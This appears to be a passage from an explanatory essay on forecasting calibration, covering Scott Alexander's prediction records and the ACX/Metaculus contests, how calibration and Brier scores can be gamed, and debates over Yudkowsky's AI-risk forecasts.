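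The log score heavily penalizes such confidence when the prediction is wrong. Alexander lost 6.6 bits by giving Roe's overturning a 1% chance, and would have lost 3.3 had he said 10%. If the court had upheld Roe, saying 10% instead of 1% would have lowered his score by only 0.14 bits. One miss does not prove that his 1% was wrong, but he also gave a 1% chance to two other political events on the list: a state seceding, and at least ten members of Congress coming from outside the two main parties. If 1% had been right for all three, the chance of at least one happening would have been about 3%.

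Other forecasters made the same mistake. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) compares Alexander's list with rival predictions the blogger made in 2018, which also gave Roe 1%. The blogger's own grade was "a bit worse than Scott". The rival predictions included 14 ranges, each given an 80% chance of containing the right figure. Five ranges missed, when about three misses would be expected. The blogger had assumed that prices would rise less than 10% over the five years, but they rose 20%. That error alone could explain four of the misses, just as the lockdown accounted for several of Alexander's in 2020.

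Alexander made a new set of predictions for 2028, including an 80% chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine.

### From a personal record to reader contests

Alexander's bins could show whether about 70% of his 70% predictions came true, but not whether he was good at predicting. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he notes that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. The only way to judge forecasters is to compare them on the same questions.

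Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, had been publishing his own credences for Alexander's questions. For 2021, a LessWrong user compared the two with prediction markets and found that Mowshowitz beat Alexander and the markets beat both, though Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's numbers first. Sam Marks, then a graduate student, proposed that people predict independently from the same list so they could compare themselves fairly. He and Eric Neyman, another graduate student, turned the 2022 list into a contest, which Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*. Entrants could spend at most five minutes researching each question and could not look at prediction markets. Questions they left blank defaulted to Alexander's answers.

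Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* gives the results of the contest, which had 508 entrants and 71 questions. Marks and Neyman used the log score. Superforecasters are people the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team found to be unusually good at predicting.

| Forecast | Percentile among entrants |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 11th |
| Alexander | 54th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th |
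| Average of all 508 entrants | 84th |
| Average of 12 superforecasters | 97th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th |

The markets had an advantage because traders could research for as long as they liked. Alexander answered first, which put him at a disadvantage because everyone else could see his numbers. A middling rank is still compatible with the good calibration he showed in most years, because the log score also rewards discrimination. He was disappointed that LessWrong users did not do significantly better than other entrants.

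The contest also gave people a reason to misstate their credences, so a high rank is poor evidence that someone is well-calibrated. Honest credences give the best expected log score, but a prize for first place encourages entrants to gamble on an extreme one. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning. He thought others were underrating the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he raised his probability of an invasion and adjusted his answers on inflation and asset prices to match, since "last place was no worse than second". The entrant who came eighth admitted to deliberate overconfidence for the same reason.

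The contests soon grew beyond the blog. *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), from the forecasting website Metaculus, offered 50 questions as a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023* reports that about 3,300 people entered without seeing anyone else's answers, and 460 then tried to combine those answers into a better forecast. Metaculus took over as host for 2024 at Alexander's invitation, with $2,500 in prizes, according to *Metaculus Hosts ACX 2024 Prediction Contest*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that a bot came ninth out of 2,975 participants in the contest before the then-current one.

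Readers now suggest the questions as well. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced a prize pool of $10,000 and invited people to enter bots. Metaculus ranks entrants on the forecasts they had in place on 17 January, and the last questions will be settled at the end of December.

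## Judging whether a claim to be well-calibrated means much

Forecasters who write their own questions can be well-calibrated without being good at forecasting. Mowshowitz criticised Alexander's method for this reason in 2020, after going through Alexander's predictions for 2019. He thinks that anyone who gives probabilities should be able to pass a calibration check, but that passing it proves little.

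### Two ways to fake a good record

The simplest trick Mowshowitz describes is to choose statements whose odds are obvious. Someone who wants their 90% predictions to come true 90% of the time could repeatedly predict that a ten-sided die will not land on seven.

The problem in his other example is harder to spot. A forecaster gives 75% to a set of statements, half of them certain and half coin flips. About three-quarters come true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, although none of the statements had a 75% chance. The forecaster may be cheating, or may be unable to tell the two kinds apart.

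Two equally well-calibrated forecasters can get different Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose half the statements are certain to be true and half are coin flips. A forecaster who says 75% for every statement scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, on each certain one. On the coin flips, the same forecaster scores 0.0625 half the time and 0.5625 the other half, an average of 0.3125. The average over both kinds is 0.1875. A forecaster who says 100% for the certain statements and 50% for the coin flips is just as well calibrated but averages 0.125.

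The second forecaster has better discrimination, and one can measure how much better by splitting the Brier score in two. Suppose a bin with credence *p* holds a share *w* of all the predictions, and a fraction *f* of those come true. Adding up over the bins:

Brier score = sum of *w*(*p* − *f*)² + sum of *w f*(1 − *f*)

The first sum measures calibration and is zero when every bin's credence matches the share of its statements that are true. The second measures discrimination, which Foster and Hart (2022) call refinement in *Calibeating*. It is zero when each bin contains only true statements or only false ones, and largest when every bin is half true and half false.

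| Credence in certain statements | Credence in coin flips | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.135 |

The forecaster in the last row is off by ten percentage points in both bins but scores much better than the perfectly calibrated one in the first row.

Alexander's 230 predictions at 60% to 90% confidence in 2016, 2020 and 2021 have a Brier score of 0.183. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.003 of that, about what a perfectly calibrated person would get by chance with that many predictions. The other 0.180 depends on how much he knew and how unpredictable his questions were, and nobody can separate the two from his record alone.

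### Calibration without knowledge

Scoring people only on calibration encourages them to hedge and so hide what they know, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985. Suppose there are ten certain statements and ten coin flips. An honest forecaster puts the coin flips in their own 50% bin, but ten coins often won't land heads exactly five times, so the calibration part of the Brier score, where lower is better, averages 0.0125. Saying 75% for all twenty spreads the same random variation over a larger bin and halves the average to 0.00625. The Brier score as a whole does not reward this, because it is a proper scoring rule.

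A forecaster can even become calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain a theorem they first published in 1998. It concerns someone who forecasts rain every day and then learns whether it rained. By using a certain method to choose the forecasts partly at random, the forecaster can make the calibration part almost certain to shrink towards zero in the long run, whatever the weather.

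Their proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, they could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed set of percentages, and be almost perfectly calibrated. So the forecaster has a good reply to any strategy they know. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that works against every strategy the opponent could use. The randomness matters because an opponent who could foresee every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise.

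Even perfect calibration is therefore not proof of expertise. Rationalists' records still have some value, because the method requires a long series of forecasts, with the result of each one known before the next. Alexander instead makes a year's predictions at once and grades them at the end.

Foster and Hart propose testing experts by the Brier score instead. A forecaster who knows nothing cannot get that score close to zero. If each day's rain is a coin flip, no method can score below 0.25 in the long run. Relabelling an expert's forecasts afterwards, as in Yudkowsky's "million-to-one" example, removes the calibration part of the score and leaves the discrimination part unchanged. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can improve the score as much in the long run without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the share of rainy days among earlier days that had the same forecast.

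Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on a forecast. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) prove that people who do what is best according to perfectly calibrated forecasts could not, in hindsight, have done better by treating every "70%" as some other number. They might still have done much better with a more knowledgeable forecaster.

### Four candidates at 20% each

Mowshowitz found a real example in Alexander's predictions for 2019. Alexander gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic presidential field at the end of the year. Mowshowitz thought this was sloppy. Biden was a former vice president who led the polls for most of the race, while O'Rourke was a congressman who had narrowly lost one exciting election. That also left only 20% for about 16 other candidates, whose combined chance Mowshowitz put at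 30 to 40%.

Calibration would hardly show the problem, because one of the four predictions would come true whichever candidate was leading, and one in four is close to 20%. The Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.19 in every case. Someone who gave Biden 50% and the others 10% each would score 0.07 if Biden led and 0.27 if one of the other three did, so their score would depend on whether they had told the candidates apart correctly.

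Alexander replied that in December 2018 nobody knew whether Biden would run. His 20% was higher than the betting markets' figure, and he had made money by betting on it. Mowshowitz agreed that the markets' figure had been too low but still thought 20% was too low. Alexander also doubted that anyone could grade old predictions without being influenced by hindsight.

Alexander's main defence was that calibration is one of the few checks available where no market exists, such as on whether the coronavirus would become a global pandemic or whether he would be happier if he quit his job. This is a good reason to check calibration, since nobody else is likely to forecast his happiness. He can also test his discrimination without a rival, by comparing his Brier score with the score he would have got by using one credence throughout. Of the 230 predictions above, 73% came true, so giving each one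 a credence of 73% would have scored 0.197. His lower score of 0.183 shows that he had some ability to tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones.

### Calibration as a mark of status

The economist Bryan Caplan praised Alexander's scoring in an Econlib post, but some of his readers were less impressed. One noticed that in 2016 Alexander had been right more often than he had predicted in every confidence bin except 60%. This reader suggested that Alexander was bad at estimating probabilities, had made too few predictions, or was "sandbagging" (deliberately understating his confidence). Another suspected that he was predicting only things he felt sure of, perhaps without realising it. A third wanted a controlled study of more than one person.

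Sandbagging is the easier worry to answer, because it worsens the Brier score. Someone who is right 81% of the time but says 70% worsens their score by about 0.012. Choosing safe questions is a more serious problem, because it improves the score.

In calibration trivia at rationalist meetups, players answer questions and say how likely their answers are to be right. One organiser reports that almost every time, someone points out that they could write nonsense, give it a 0.0001% chance of being right, and get nearly perfect calibration and a nearly perfect Brier score. The organiser compares this to buying a black belt online, and displays the number of correct answers beside the Brier scores so that nobody is fooled. Several players replied that the game needs better rules. Critch's game avoids the problem because its scale starts at 50%.

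Other people claim to be good forecasters without any scored record. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by the LessWrong user Jotto999, compares them to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever markets fall. Jotto999 argues that people who want prestige for forecasting should record their predictions in advance, word them so everyone can agree on the outcome, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. One commenter added that few rationalists have a substantial record, although the community does far better than most.

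Some members of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the rationalists, think their community overrates calibration because great achievements don't depend on it. One of them cited Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose improved wheat is often said to have saved a billion people from hunger, as an example. Borlaug may well have known which of his experiments were likely to work, but this person doubted that he had calibrated expectations for his career, or needed them. Successful politicians and company founders often seem far too confident, though the same person admitted that many unsuccessful ones do too. Someone else argued that people should display more confidence than the evidence supports because confidence attracts allies. A mathematician replied that this is advice about how confident to appear, and that unwarranted confidence can also make investors trust a founder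 less.

An accurate view of the odds doesn't have to discourage people from ambitious projects. Elon Musk is said to have given Tesla and SpaceX each a 10% chance of success. At those odds, a project is worth attempting if success would be worth more than ten times what it costs.

Mowshowitz defends calibration as a basic qualification because checking it shows whether someone is trying to give accurate numbers. For example, the cartoonist Scott Adams used to announce that events were 100% certain. According to Mowshowitz, Adams meant only that they were likelier than his audience thought, and a calibration check would quickly show that his percentages were not estimates.

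### Rare and distant events

A single outcome can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. Adams gave Donald Trump a 98% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the election forecaster Nate Silver gave him roughly 25% just before the vote. On that event, Adams lost 0.03 bits and Silver lost 2. But Mowshowitz thinks Silver's forecast was very good, because the result was so close that anything from 20 to 40% was reasonable even in hindsight. Adams would score worse than Silver over a long record, but some questions don't have one.

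For rationalists, the most important of these is whether advanced AI will kill everyone, which Yudkowsky considers very likely. He has mocked forecasters on Metaculus, whose estimates of when powerful AI will arrive kept moving in what he called "excruciatingly predictable directions". Jotto999 objects that Yudkowsky has not published forecasts that could be fairly compared with theirs. Yudkowsky says he avoids naming years because he fears his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and because such dates can harm people's mental health. Jotto999 answers that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky cannot know how good his intuitions are unless he tests them.

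Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he worried about AI decades before most people. His critics answer that being early, or founding a successful community, is not the same as giving accurate probabilities. Another defender accused the critics of a double standard for dismissing Yudkowsky's informal successes as impossible to score but welcoming an equally informal list of his failures.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had compiled that list in June 2022. He argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other established researchers. He described his examples as cherry-picked, and later said he should have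 explained how he chose them. The examples are therefore a reason for suspicion, but readers can't use them to work out how often Yudkowsky is wrong.

One researcher replied that a mixed record comes with having original ideas, and that readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas seriously, because knowing which dangers to consider matters more than having the exact probability. Another researcher disagreed, since where money should go can depend on the probability. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. At 95%, it does so in one in 20, and at 50%, in one in two. Participants disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's figure was closer to 99.99% or 95%, a difference that changes the value of preventing such a pandemic by a factor of 500.

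Yudkowsky has accepted some tests that others can score. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%. Models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in 2025, enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Yudkowsky therefore beat Christiano by at least one bit on the log score. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have beaten him by only about 0.13 bits. This is fair evidence that Yudkowsky was the better judge of how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it is only one question and does not test his view that AI will kill everyone.

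Some people argue that short-term questions cannot show how good anyone's long-term judgment is. Jotto999 replies that even if most people do no better than chance on 30-year questions, those who are calibrated on three-year questions are more likely to do well than those who are not. This is a plausible assumption, but nobody can grade those 30-year forecasts yet. The long-range forecasts that researchers have graded are discouraging. Foster and Vohra quote Tetlock's results for ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005, in which optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

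### Does the feeling of being sure carry over?

Many people object to giving probabilities for events that happen only once, such as Barack Obama's 2012 run for president. Critch answers that a credence describes which bets a person would take. Someone 70% sure that Obama would win would find a bet on him as attractive as a bet on a roulette wheel with 70% of its slots marked "win". Critch agrees that a single prediction cannot be well or badly calibrated. But the inner signs of confidence that the game trains recur across different events, so a record of past predictions shows how far to trust those signs.

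Critch claims only "some hope" that calibration carries over from one subject to another, and studies of training have found mixed results. Those studies also used questions whose answers were already known or arrived within months or a few years. To support Critch's reply on questions like AI risk, researchers would need to show that people who are calibrated on short-term questions remain better calibrated than others on unfamiliar questions that take decades to settle.

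The inner signs of confidence may also differ between trivia and other questions. A trivia player's confidence comes from a few seconds of trying to remember something. Someone who has spent twenty years defending a theory among admirers may feel just as sure for different reasons, and trivia scores would not measure how reliable that feeling is.

### Checks a reader can make

When judging a calibration record, it is most useful to know who chose the questions. If other people chose them, the forecaster could not fill the list with safe statements, but may still have been free to skip hard questions. It also helps to know how many predictions there were, since even a hundred are too few to reveal a moderate error, and how many of them depended on the same event.

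Comparing forecasters on the same questions, as Alexander's contests do, can also mislead. Lewis (2020) warns in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* that the top scorers on any single question are usually overconfident people who said 0% or 100% on the first day and got lucky. Lewis's own rank on the site Good Judgement Open ranged from the top 0.1% on one set of questions to around the 60th percentile on another. People who update more often can also score better just because their forecasts are more recent, so a fair comparison uses forecasts made at the same time.

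Where a market exists, Mowshowitz suggests a test that treats the forecaster and the market as equals. If the market price is 50% and the forecaster's estimate is 60%, the forecaster buys one contract at 50% and one at 60%, paying an average of 55%. They can expect a profit only if the true chance is above 55%, and so closer to their estimate than to the market's. Mowshowitz expects almost everyone to fail, and says he has clearly passed only once without relying on pure calculation.

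The record should also cover the same kind of question as the new claim, over a similar length of time. When no such record exists, a reader can still check whether a person's credences fit together. For the end of 2019, Alexander gave Trump a 90% chance of still being president, but only a 70% chance of being the favourite for the Republican nomination. Together, these implied at least a 20% chance that Trump would be in office without being the favourite, twice the 10% chance that he would have left office. Mowshowitz thought this made little sense when Trump had no serious challenger. Alexander replied that it had seemed more plausible in late 2018, when even some Republicans were complaining about Trump's handling of a government shutdown.
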